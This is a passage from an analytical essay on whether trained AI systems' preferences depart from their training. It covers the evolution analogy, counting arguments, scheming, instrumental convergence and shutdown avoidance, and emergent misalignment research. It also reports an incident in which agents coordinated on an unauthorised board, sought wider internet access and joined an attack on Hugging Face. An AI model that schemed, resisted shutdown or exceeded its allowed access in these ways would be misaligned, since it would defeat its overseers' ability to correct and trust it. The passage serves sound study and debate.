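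People often act against what their innate reward circuits would favor. Byrnes says he does not want cocaine, although it would activate his reward circuits strongly, and Turner's example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade is more extreme. Over longer periods, however, Byrnes sees societies drifting towards innate rewards. Ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl all trigger these rewards more directly than what came before them. An individual can decline any of these, but whole societies have moved towards them as technology made them available. He worries that artificial companions could similarly replace friendship and love, which technology doesn't yet imitate very well.

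The objection's importance also depends on how much of what people value is learned. In an answer to CuriousApe11 (2023), *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Byrnes says that psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby give learning during life a smaller role than he does. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the psychologists' view, and that this accounts for some of the disagreement. If the psychologists are right, natural selection shaped adult preferences fairly directly, and the original comparison is better than Pope allows. The role of learning may also vary between preferences, since newborns already like sugar but nobody is born wanting to be a priest or a mathematician.

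### A designer who comes back later

Byrnes thinks the worry remains under his version of the comparison. He imagines a demigod, Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning process and a set of innate rewards. For example, pain discourages injury, and a detector on the tongue rewards them for eating sugar when they are hungry. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it until it works, and leaves. Ev stands for AI developers, and the innate rewards stand for the reward function they write.

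When she returns in 2025, much of what she sees surprises her. People care intensely about tattoos and the position of Jupiter. Some dislike the hunger she gave them and take Ozempic to reduce it. She meant the drive to explore for the local landscape, but it keeps people indoors playing video games. In her tests, humans had mostly done what fitness required, even though fitness was not their goal. This mattered more as they learned to reshape their surroundings.

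Byrnes invented Ev and her surprise, but the story has some weight because it retells real history, in which human bodies and innate rewards stayed roughly the same while behaviour changed enormously. The story also addresses one of Pope's complaints, since Ev designs the rewards carefully and with a purpose.

Byrnes considers the reply that Ev was not very clever and that developers could foresee more than she did. He hopes they could, but thinks that many surprises look predictable only afterwards, and that a capable AI will have options its developers never thought of. He gives more weight to the reply that Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch an AI while it works, inspect it and correct it. He says this "really changes the mental image", but doubts that developers will keep up.

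### Are humans a failure by evolution's standard?

Jacob Cannell argues the opposite in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He measures a species' success by how many copies of its genes exist, and puts humans at more than 10,000 if a typical great ape species scores 1. He thinks Soares ignores this score and criticises a detail of the design, that people do not consciously pursue fitness. An AI that served human values as well as humans have served genetic fitness would be, he writes, "the positive singularity of our wildest dreams".

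Cannell also points out that if intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproducing, we might find the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs that died out. We have found none, but this is weak evidence, because we would also find none if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build cities.

Commenters on his essay reply that natural selection does not favour large numbers. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and the two can conflict. One commenter describes a gene that helps its carriers slightly but harms everyone in the species a little for each copy that exists. To put numbers on this, suppose that a share $p$ of a population carries the gene, that each individual has one parent, and that the average numbers of surviving offspring are

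$$\text{carriers: } 1.05\,(1 - 0.2p) \qquad \text{others: } 1 - 0.2p$$

Carriers of the gene always leave 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers. If they start at 1 per cent of the population, they make up more than half of it after 100 generations and over 99 per cent after 200. By then individuals leave about 0.84 offspring each on average, so the population shrinks by 16 per cent per generation, even though natural selection has favoured the gene throughout.

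Cannell answers that a gene like this may destroy its own species, so selection among larger groups works against it. He also says the exact measure doesn't matter as long as humans do well on any reasonable one. The commenters reply that most selection happens among genes within a population. They add that anyone who picks a striking result and then claims it was the goal of the search all along will never find a misaligned result.

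The population figures show that a preference for proxies can produce a very good score for a long time, but not what happens as options keep growing. Farming and medicine allowed more children to survive, and most people already wanted their children to live, so greater ability raised the population. Contraception then allowed people to have fewer children, and Byrnes notes that most countries now have birth rates well below replacement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system followed a similar path, with gains first and losses later. Human birth rates might recover because groups that want more children will become more common, but that takes many generations, and technology changes faster.

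Soares doubts that parents would stop loving their children if the children could exchange their genomes for some other way of storing the same information. Love and gene copying overlap today but could separate completely. He infers that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future it made would not be very good. He presents this as separate from, and more controversial than, his claim that humans are not fitness maximisers, and it needs its own support. Cannell can fairly say that love and gene copying have not separated completely.

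### Breeding and domestication

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano regards natural selection as a weak comparison and prefers animal breeding, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the range of present human behaviour. He also finds it plausible that, if the smartest friendly people ran the breeding programme carefully and never stopped, it would fail only at abilities far beyond today's.

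*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, develops this disagreement. The optimist points to loyal dogs and meaty livestock, and expects that dogs bred for intelligence as well as friendliness would still be approximately friendly when they began to surpass us. The pessimist gives two cases in which breeding went wrong. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate larvae instead of ones that bred less. Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less.

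These cases fail for different reasons. The hens did what the score rewarded, because a bully lays more eggs than the hens she bullies. A breeder could fix the score by comparing whole coops. With the insects, restraint and cannibalism both produced small populations, so selecting for small populations did not determine which one would appear. The optimist replies that a breeder who thought carefully about the selection pressure would not be surprised by such results. But the people who ran these programmes knew their animals well, and someone training a general AI has far more possibilities to consider.

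Breeding is still a better description of what AI companies do, since they choose the training material, look at the results and try again. But the analogy is limited as evidence because no breeder has ever produced an animal more intelligent than the breeder. Dogs are reliably friendly when they have only a dog's range of options and are watched by people who understand nearly everything a dog can do. Christiano's claim about abilities far beyond those of present humans and the optimist's claim about clever dogs are both extrapolations from cases like this.

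In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich also distinguish natural selection from domestication, but they do so to answer Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition among AI systems will make them selfish and power-seeking. Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, all of which AI systems arguably meet: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better, and offspring inherit the difference.

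Boudry and Friederich reply that these conditions are minimal and that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In typical natural selection, small, undirected changes pass from parents to offspring. AI developers copy ideas from their rivals, replace whole designs at once, and can partly foresee what a change will do. They also choose which systems to keep, and may well choose obedient, unaggressive ones, as farmers do with cattle. Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless competition between companies need not favour selfish machines. They agree with Hendrycks that natural selection could make AI systems very dangerous if the systems "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

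Their argument is about selfishness, and they explicitly set aside the possibility that a system might seek power as a means to some other goal. It therefore does not rebut Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect trouble from preferences that merely differ from the intended ones, because many such preferences could pass a keeper's tests for docility.

### The genome bottleneck

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection in an important way, but they think the difference makes humanlike values less likely. They explain why in the supplement's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four types and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Everything that natural selection built into the brain had to be encoded within that limit.

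Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. The supplement's example is Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. At two bytes each, its 405 billion weights fill 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the human genome. Training also supplies information much faster than natural selection does. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that natural selection could add only a handful of bits of information to the genome in each generation of our ancestors, whereas each batch of text gives gradient descent a slope for every weight.

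They argue that humans came to care about honesty partly because genes can encode only limited information. Our ancestors needed to seem honest long before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. A few genes could not hold a full guide to safe lying. Genes that made people care about honesty were a much more compact way to make them seem honest, and the same goes for friendship. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce the appearance of honesty or friendship without the simple trait behind it.

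*Human Values Are Contingent*, in the supplement, gives a similar account of empathy. Early humans needed to predict one another, and because their brains were alike, they could use their own reactions as a model of other people's. Simulating another person's feelings affects one's own, which may be why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn to predict people some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the true history is probably more complicated. They also think that culture mattered, and give the example of the Christian belief in equality before God, which helped to end slavery.

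They concede that evolution would almost certainly not produce humanlike values again if it restarted from about the level of a jellyfish, and that most evolved animals lack such values now. Male lions, for instance, kill other lions' cubs. They caution against biological analogies in general and recommend care with even narrow ones. They also admit that natural selection can sometimes find deeper tricks than gradient descent, because it can change how a whole organism is built, while gradient descent only sets the parameters of a fixed design.

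They use the similarity between evolution and training to argue that preferences will depart from the score, and the differences to argue that the result will not be humanlike. These claims are consistent, because any search that scores only behaviour might produce proxies, while the details of the search determine which ones. But the more the details matter, the less we can learn from the human case about how far an AI's preferences will depart from its training.

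The wide channel can also support the opposite conclusion. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that natural selection gave very sparse feedback, in effect only which genes survived, so the drives it produced depended on many accidents. Developers can score billions of outputs in as much detail as they like, which leaves far fewer possible solutions. The genome also had no room for an explicit concept of fitness, and nobody had that concept until recently, but language models already have the concept of honesty when their reward training starts.

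Which effect is stronger depends on the inductive bias of gradient descent. If it is strongly biased towards simple solutions, it may produce one general trait, either honesty or the habit of saying what raters believe. If it mostly adds patterns one at a time, the model may be honest in familiar conversations but not always in others. Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards the second possibility. They guess that Llama is an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns, partly because it performs only about 500 sequential steps per token. They call this a "wild guess" and say that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow, so it is a poor basis for predictions about later systems.

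### What one case can support

Human evolution shows that a search can select for one quantity for a very long time and still produce a general intelligence that doesn't pursue it. Byrnes, who rejects the comparison with evolution for most purposes, thinks it is a perfectly good example of this divergence, and so does the optimist in the dialogue. Maze agents show the same possibility on a small scale. Human evolution also shows that the divergence can persist even in minds able to understand exactly what selected them, and that it can grow as those minds invent new options.

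The human case is much weaker evidence that divergence is likely. Suppose that, before considering humans, someone thinks every frequency of divergence between 0 and 100 per cent is equally plausible. Seeing one case of divergence raises the expected frequency from one half to two thirds, but still leaves a one in four chance that divergence happens less than half the time. Even this small update assumes that human evolution and AI training are examples of the same kind of process, which the critics deny.

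The main reason humans don't pursue genetic fitness may be that our ancestors lacked the concept while natural selection was shaping their drives. If so, human evolution is weak evidence about language models, which can learn the concept of what they are trained for. But the main reason may instead be that many different preferences fit the same behaviour, which applies fully to language models. Human history alone can't distinguish these explanations, and adding other species doesn't help much, since squirrels, for example, don't pursue fitness but also lack the concept. Experiments on trained networks can distinguish them.

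Human evolution is weakest as evidence that trained preferences are unpredictable, because nobody was there to try to predict them. The optimist in the dialogue believes that aliens watching early humans could have foreseen that the humans' descendants would care about sex and sugar rather than gene frequency. The pessimist agrees that sane aliens could have, and says they would also foresee that today's language models will care about things people have no words for. Even if the aliens could have predicted a taste for sugar, ice cream would have been harder to predict.

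If training corresponds to learning during a lifetime, there are billions of cases to study instead of one. Human reward circuits produce some preferences very reliably, since almost everyone likes sweet food, avoids pain and wants company. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people nevertheless differ widely in their moral values, which an engineer who needed repeatable results would consider a bad sign. Some of these differences are predictable too. For example, a child's future religion can be predicted far better from the country and family it grows up in than from its genome. However, all these people have nearly the same brain and the same innate rewards, which an AI does not share.

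## Can a trained agent's preferences be worked out from first principles?

In chapter 4 of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment about ice cream to argue that nobody can work out from an AI's training what the AI will want once it has many more options. The argument's strength depends on how detailed a prediction developers need, and on what anyone knows about the preferences that training tends to produce.

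### Ice cream and bear fat

*IABIED Book Review*, a January 2026 essay, retells a thought experiment in which aliens study early humans and try to predict what the humans' descendants will want. One alien expects people to care only about passing on their genes, and so to have sex only when they want children. Another correctly expects people to have a collection of drives that used to go together with having children, such as a liking for tasty food.

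Even an alien with the better theory would struggle to name the food. It could work out that human taste buds respond to fat and sugar, which supply energy, and to salt, which the body has to keep at a certain level. But according to Signore Galilei's *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025), bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits this description at least as well as ice cream does. Honey is about 82 per cent sugar and animal fat is almost pure fat, so an equal mixture contains more than twice as much of each as ice cream does.

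Signore Galilei made the dish. Of the six people who tried it and answered a survey, three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one called it a tie. The survey is weak evidence because they had all volunteered to eat bear fat and were comparing it with their memory of ice cream, but the aliens' guess would not have been absurd.

The book's AI version is Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to delight users so that they keep paying. Delighted users partly satisfy Mink's drives, much as berries partly satisfy a taste for sweetness. Once Mink is powerful, its favorite conversations might be strings of nonsense, which training never ruled out because no user ever typed them. The book calls the link between Mink's training and its wants "modestly complicated and, therefore, too complicated to predict".

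On Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that knowing a mind's training tells us nothing about what it will want. A commenter replies that Yudkowsky's point was only that nobody can reliably predict the details. Predicting that humans will want "something sweet and fatty" is useful to anyone planning to sell them food, but it would mislead someone who needed to know whether the food will contain calories, because people also invented artificial sweeteners. Developers often need that kind of detail. The prediction that a support agent will want "something to do with users' reactions" fits both an agent that fixes faults and one that talks users out of noticing them.

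### What "unpredictable" could mean

A trained agent's preferences may be unpredictable only because present theory is too weak. If so, research could solve the problem, though perhaps not before someone builds a very capable agent. Eclipses were similarly unpredictable until astronomers found the regularities behind them.

There may also be no quicker way to predict an agent's preferences than to train it. The easiest way to find out what move a chess program will make is usually to run it, even for the programmers who wrote it. Developers could likewise train an agent and study the result, but they would learn its preferences only after building it. In Brown and Young's mazes, however, a simple model predicted most of the agents' choices, so a quicker method does sometimes exist.

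Alternatively, small accidents during training could change which preferences an agent develops. Training the same agent twice might then produce different preferences, just as fine-tuned copies of BERT learned different rules. A good result in one run would be weak evidence about the next, although developers could keep the copy that turned out well if they could recognise it.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict". They also suggest that the preferences might be so chaotic that a second attempt would give a different result.

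In an online discussion after the book came out, a critic who shares its fear of superintelligence argued that deep learning has turned out much more regular than this. Draxler and colleagues showed in 2018 that continuous paths of low loss connect the results of different training runs. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on different data learn such similar internal representations that one model can use another's without extra training.

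These findings count against the idea that every run ends somewhere completely different, but they are less informative about preferences. The low-loss paths connect networks that score well, and networks with different preferences can all score well in training. The copies of BERT presumably shared most of their representations too, since they began from the same pre-trained model, yet they disagreed on unusual sentences. Regularities in training make it possible in principle to predict preferences, but someone still has to find the rule that links the two.

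### The counting argument

The book's supplement gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, any of which could lead it to paint the barn. Most likely, it would have many such preferences at once. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to why an AI would pursue anything but its training target is that there are many ways to perform well in training.

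This suggests a counting argument. Most training-compatible preferences are not the ones the developers intended, so training will probably produce an unintended one. To get from "most" to "probably", the argument needs a weight $\mu(U)$ for each preference $U$, which says how readily the training method produces it. Mathematicians call such a system of weights a measure. If $C$ is the set of training-compatible preferences, as before, and $G$ is the set that the developers would accept, the chance of an acceptable result is

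$$\Pr(U \in G \mid U \in C) = \frac{\sum_{U \in G \cap C} \mu(U)}{\sum_{U \in C} \mu(U)}$$

Simple counting gives every preference the same weight.

Carlsmith discusses an argument of this kind in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether a model might perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. He calls this scheming. The argument is that there are "more" schemers, in the sense that a very wide range of long-term goals could lead a model to scheme, whereas a model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal.

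*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible problems. A vast number of functions give the right answer on all 992. The share of these that also get more than half of the other problems right is so small that standard high-precision software can't compute it. By simple counting, the network should have failed on almost every new problem, but networks trained this way do learn to add.

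Ordinary training finds networks that do well on new data, even though other networks fit the training data and do badly on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced some of these bad networks by rewarding a network for doing badly on data outside its training set. They were nearly perfect on the training data, no better than chance on new data, and often close in their weights to networks that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training avoids them because it favors some of the functions that fit the training data over others.

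According to Belrose and Pope, the underlying mistake is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. Possibilities can be divided up in many ways, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a chord is chosen at random. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if the chord is chosen by picking two endpoints, 1/2 by picking a point along a radius, and 1/4 by picking a midpoint anywhere in the circle. Each method treats its possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no answer until someone says how the chord is chosen. Likewise, nobody can say how probable an agent's preferences are without saying how they are chosen.

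### Carlsmith's weaker version

Carlsmith puts more trust in what he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid them all. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled". He roughly estimates a 25 per cent chance that a goal-directed model would scheme if it were somewhat better than humans, aware of its situation, and trained with baseline methods on varied real-world tasks.

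Belrose and Pope reply that a vague argument that models will overfit, or fail to generalise beyond their training data, would sound just as convincing and be just as wrong. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

The parallel with overfitting is a good one, but it supports less than they take from it. Theorists were right to give overfitting substantial weight until experiments answered the question. A hazy argument can justify taking a possibility seriously until someone tests it, which is roughly how Carlsmith uses it, but it can't justify near certainty. The success of networks at addition can't justify a 0.1 per cent probability of scheming either, because the new addition problems were like the ones in training, while scheming concerns what a model does when it gains opportunities it never had in training.

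Belrose and Pope also deny that an AI has a goal separate from its behaviour. They think it learns a set of habits that different situations trigger, and that talk of goals is a way of summarising those habits. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all such dots were flies, natural selection couldn't favour one aim over the other. In their view it didn't need to, because it only had to produce frogs that behave properly in the situations they are likely to meet.

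This resolves the puzzle only while frogs live among flies. If someone throws black pellets into the pond, it matters which description predicts the next snap, whether or not the frog has anything in its head that counts as a goal. Similarly, if we define an agent's preferences by its choices, we can drop the idea of a hidden goal, but we may still not know how the agent will choose among options that are new to it. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

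### Counting networks instead of functions

Some defenders of the counting argument reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's weights instead of functions. Training searches through these settings, and many of them can produce the same function. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger argues that simpler functions correspond to more settings, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

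Byrnes explains why counting and simplicity amount to the same thing. A simple specification uses few of the available bits, and the rest can take any value, so many combinations of bits produce it.

To see how this works, imagine a network with 20 weights, each of which is either on or off. Suppose 1,000 unintended preferences fit the training data and each requires one exact setting of all 20 weights. If the intended preference requires only some of the weights to have particular values, the rest are free, and every combination of them counts in its favour. The chance of getting the intended preference from a random choice among all the settings that fit is then:

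| Weights that the intended preference fixes | Settings that produce it | Settings that produce another | Chance of the intended preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 51% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 1,000 | 97% |

In all three rows, unintended preferences outnumber the intended one by 1,000 to 1. We can predict almost nothing about the result from that ratio unless we also know how simple each preference is for this particular network.

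Byrnes thinks the corrected count still gives reason to worry about a powerful agent. There are very many possible goals other than helpfulness, and a network can end up with an arbitrary one without a complicated specification, because "the goal is whatever happens to be stored here" is short. An agent that understands its training also has reason to give the right answers whatever its goal is, so that it can pursue that goal later. Nearly every goal is then compatible with the training data. He grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, which makes deception somewhat less likely. He would also agree that counting provides negligible evidence for doom if this kind of scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

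The two sides are partly talking about different agents. If an agent doesn't reason about its own training, each varied example can rule out wrong preferences, and a bias toward simplicity usually excludes the rest. The repaired CoinRun agent learned to go to the coin, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the few levels with a moved coin. More examples of the same kind might not help if the agent does reason about its training and has a long-term goal worth protecting.

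A commenter objects that once possible preferences have different weights, counting them doesn't show which are likely. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet one can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6. The objection is fair, but the coin is an easy case because the throws are direct evidence of its bias. Training examples give only indirect evidence about choices that never came up in training, so those choices also depend on the inductive bias.

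The critic in the discussion that followed the book made a similar complaint. If training produced preferences as arbitrary as the book's argument implies, it would be hard to explain how training a chatbot on people's ratings works at all. Language models even follow instructions in languages that their instruction training hardly covered. The book's defenders answered that a bias towards simple functions doesn't imply a bias towards safe ones, and that the reasonable starting assumption is that nobody knows how to choose the right data. The critic largely agreed, and said the argument should then be about which data would produce the intended behaviour, not about how many other networks could have passed the test.

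### What might supply the weights

A simplicity bias is the best supported candidate for a first principle for predicting an agent's preferences. *IABIED Book Review* gives a common explanation for this bias. Networks that generalise well tend to lie in broad, flat regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so gradient descent is more likely to end up there. This explains why an agent trained to open many doors will probably open a new one. It also suggests that a very complicated preference is unlikely unless the training data require it.

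Simplicity doesn't distinguish the intended preference from other simple ones. Belrose and Pope point out that "simple" has no fixed meaning, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A network's internal language may differ from ours. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that image classifiers often rely on patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the right label. Such a pattern may be simple for the network even if its developers would find it very strange.

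John Wentworth's idea of natural abstractions addresses this worry. A natural abstraction is a high-level concept, such as "tree" or "person", that many different learners arrive at because it summarises a lot of detail efficiently. The findings of Moschella and colleagues fit this idea. If human values are also natural abstractions, a capable AI should learn the concept of human values by learning about the world. Some people hope that it would then adopt those values. This argument is known as "alignment by default".

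Natural abstractions could make it predictable that a support agent will have the concept of a solved problem, but the hope also depends on predicting whether the agent will use that concept to rank its options. "The user's approval" is probably just as natural a concept, and knowing that an agent has both isn't enough to tell which one it uses. Shared concepts would therefore make a taste for nonsense like Mink's less likely, but not a taste for praise. Wentworth himself defends a corrected version of the counting argument. Still, shared concepts would make developers' work much easier, because developers could state the likely candidates in words and design situations that distinguish between them.

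Pre-training on human text goes further, since text contains people's choices as well as their concepts. A model that continues human text well will tend to choose as the people in it do, and developers can get a fair idea of its behaviour by looking at the data. Later training usually penalises moving far from this behaviour, which keeps much of it in place. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. It adds, in a passage that the review quotes, that the misbehaviour the book gives as evidence of alien drives, such as a chatbot's praise of Hitler, is all too human.

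That is real evidence about present models, but it predicts a range of characters more than a particular preference. Human text contains saints, flatterers and con artists, and later training selects among them, so a model could end up with preferences that are human but unsafe, such as a con artist's. The prediction also weakens as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where the model learns from what succeeds instead of from what people wrote. Even the critic, who thinks pre-training on human data is good for alignment, doesn't expect anyone to judge a system by its data once AIs train other AIs on machine-made data faster than people can read it.

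In the example with 20 weights, pre-training might reduce the number of weights that "help the user" fixes from 15 to 5, and the number that "please the user" fixes from 20 to 4. The 1,000 strange preferences would then hardly matter. But "please the user" would have 65,536 settings and "help the user" 32,768, so the wrong preference would be twice as likely as the right one. These numbers are invented, and no one has measured the real ones. The example illustrates how knowledge of the inductive bias could rule out nearly all unintended preferences without settling the question that matters most to developers, which is whether the agent prefers to help the user or to please the user.

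### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goal

Some of an agent's behaviour may be predictable even if its goal is not. According to the hypothesis of instrumental convergence, capable agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more computers. A machine built to make paperclips could do the same.

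Shutdown is the case that researchers have studied most. Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on lets the agent choose among $n$ others, and that its values for all the outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Shutdown is then its favourite with probability

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

or 1 per cent if $n$ is 99. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves much more general results of this type for agents that pursue their goals optimally. They rest on symmetries in the environment, which ensure that for each goal best served by shutdown there are many similar goals best served by staying on.

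However, training rules out some goals, so a trained agent's goal is not arbitrary. To account for this, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals consistent with the rewards in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

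A set of goals does not specify how likely each goal is, so the proof can show that an outcome is likely only by assuming that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the set, with no bias towards goals that favour shutdown. The result extends the counting argument to outcomes that never occurred in training, where counting is more plausible because the training rewards provide little information about those outcomes.

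A variation on the earlier example shows how much the result depends on how the agent's values are assumed to be drawn. Suppose training has fixed the agent's value for shutdown at 0.9, while its values for $n$ new outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. It prefers shutdown to all of them with probability $0.9^n$, which is about 35 per cent for 10 outcomes and about one in 38,000 for 100. Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that training has given the agent a general preference for letting people switch it off. The probability that it accepts shutdown is then at least 50 per cent, however many outcomes there are, because its values for the new outcomes now depend on how it reaches them. Developers who train agents to accept correction are trying to produce this kind of preference.

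*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Krakovna and Kramar's result is analytic, not experimental, and that it replaces the assumption of an optimal agent with another idealisation. According to the paper, it is an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost at all. The paper adds that Turner, lead author of the earlier theorems, has warned against applying results about optimal agents to trained ones, because trained agents do not optimise reward.

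Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown is also far from showing that it would disempower people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Turner and colleagues make this step without extended argument. They conjectured that optimal agents with a long enough horizon tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Avoiding shutdown would lead to catastrophe if an agent believed it had to disempower humanity completely to do so, but an agent might also avoid shutdown by being useful, hiding a copy of itself, or persuading one engineer.

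Recent events provide some evidence outside the theorems. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, reported on a test in which OpenAI's agents received tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve honestly. Over 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate, and hundreds took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the agents worked hard to get better internet access, often reasoning that this generic capability might help the group. No one had asked them to do this, but someone who knew about instrumental convergence might have predicted it. We can't tell from the incident what the agents ultimately wanted, because better access would have helped with almost any aim, including simply passing the test.

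### Does unknown mean bad?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can predict what an AI will want, yet they are confident that the outcome will be bad. *IABIED Book Review* defends this combination by comparing it to a lottery, in which you have no idea which number will win but can be almost certain that it won't be yours.

However, people can be confident of losing a lottery because they know that every ticket has the same chance and roughly how many tickets there are. Someone who knew only that a draw would take place, and not whether the organiser had rigged it in their favour, could not justifiably be as confident. Developers are similarly trying to steer an agent towards the preferences they want, and the dispute is over how well they can do it.

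*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* calls the step from many possible goals to probable doom an argument from ignorance, at least when it relies on giving those goals something like equal weight. The paper argues that ignorance should make people uncertain about what AI systems will want, and expresses scepticism about confident predictions in either direction.

A commenter replies that the choice of weights hardly matters, because friendly goals get a tiny share under almost any weighting unless someone builds very specific information into it. The author answers that, of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would produce blobs of brain and hardly any would produce legs. Yet intelligent animals with legs are common, because natural selection favours legs. Training also builds in very specific information, so the commenter's exception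 may apply to trained agents.

The commenter illustrates with made-up numbers how the counting argument should be used. The chance that a randomly chosen superintelligent network is friendly might be one in $10^{9999}$. Starting from a network pre-trained on human data might raise this to about 20 per cent, and further training to perhaps 50. On these figures, the first probability has almost no effect on the last. The commenter concludes that counting is somewhat informative, but that nearly all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds.

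How many of the possible preferences count as bad depends on what the agent is for. The review cites Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile. In his example, an agent has every human value except that it doesn't care whether anyone has experiences, and it fills the universe with discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. A single agent that will decide the whole future may need preferences that are right in nearly every respect, but many more preferences will do if people only need the agent to do a job and accept correction, as Carlsmith proposes. Some defenders of the book also doubt that training reliably produces that kind of deference, but counting all possible goals does not establish this separate claim.

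Instrumental convergence is a better argument for expecting unknown preferences to be bad. If most of the goals that training might plausibly produce give an agent reason to resist correction and take resources from people, there are grounds for concern even without knowing which goal it has. Those reasons arise only if the agent cares about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be worth acquiring, has no aversion to acquiring it strong enough to outweigh the benefit, and is able to succeed.

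The book's defenders also appeal to the burden of proof. In the discussion with the critic, one of them compared AI to computer security, where a system's builders have to show that it is safe, and nobody has to prove that an attack will succeed. A developer who can't tell whether the chance of disaster is 1 per cent or 50 has a strong reason to wait, if waiting would help to find out. This argument is about what to do while preferences remain unpredictable, and it doesn't assume that most of them are harmful.

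## What do language models do when they meet situations their training did not cover?

Arguments about which preferences training tends to produce need to be checked against trained models. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models on narrow tasks and recorded how the models behaved outside those tasks, and companies have reported on models that misbehaved in use or in tests. None of these models was far more capable than its developers, so the results can't show what a very large increase in capability would do.

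Bad behaviour in a new situation can have several sources, and each predicts something different about what the model will do next:

- A stable preference leads the model to favour the same outcomes in many settings and to work around obstacles to them.
- A learned role is a character that the model plays, such as a villain from fiction. It brings a whole set of traits with it, and a different context can replace it with another character.
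- A habit is a behaviour that training strengthened. Similar situations trigger it, whether or not it achieves anything there.
- A search for score is an attempt to work out what a grader will accept and to produce that. It depends on what the model believes about the grading.

These can overlap, and a single observation often fits more than one.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples. In each one, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including harmful advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

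In one control, a model fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, so programming examples alone did not cause the change. Another control was fine-tuned on the same flawed code as the misaligned model, but in its examples the user asked for the code for a computer security class. That model gave hardly any misaligned answers, because the request changed what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

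This points to a learned role. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too, while someone who writes insecure code as an example for a class probably isn't, and human text contains many people of both kinds. Later in 2025, a team at OpenAI found more direct evidence. They identified patterns of activity inside fine-tuned models that corresponded to misaligned characters, and one of these patterns strongly controlled the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title, that the fine-tuning draws on a character the model already had.

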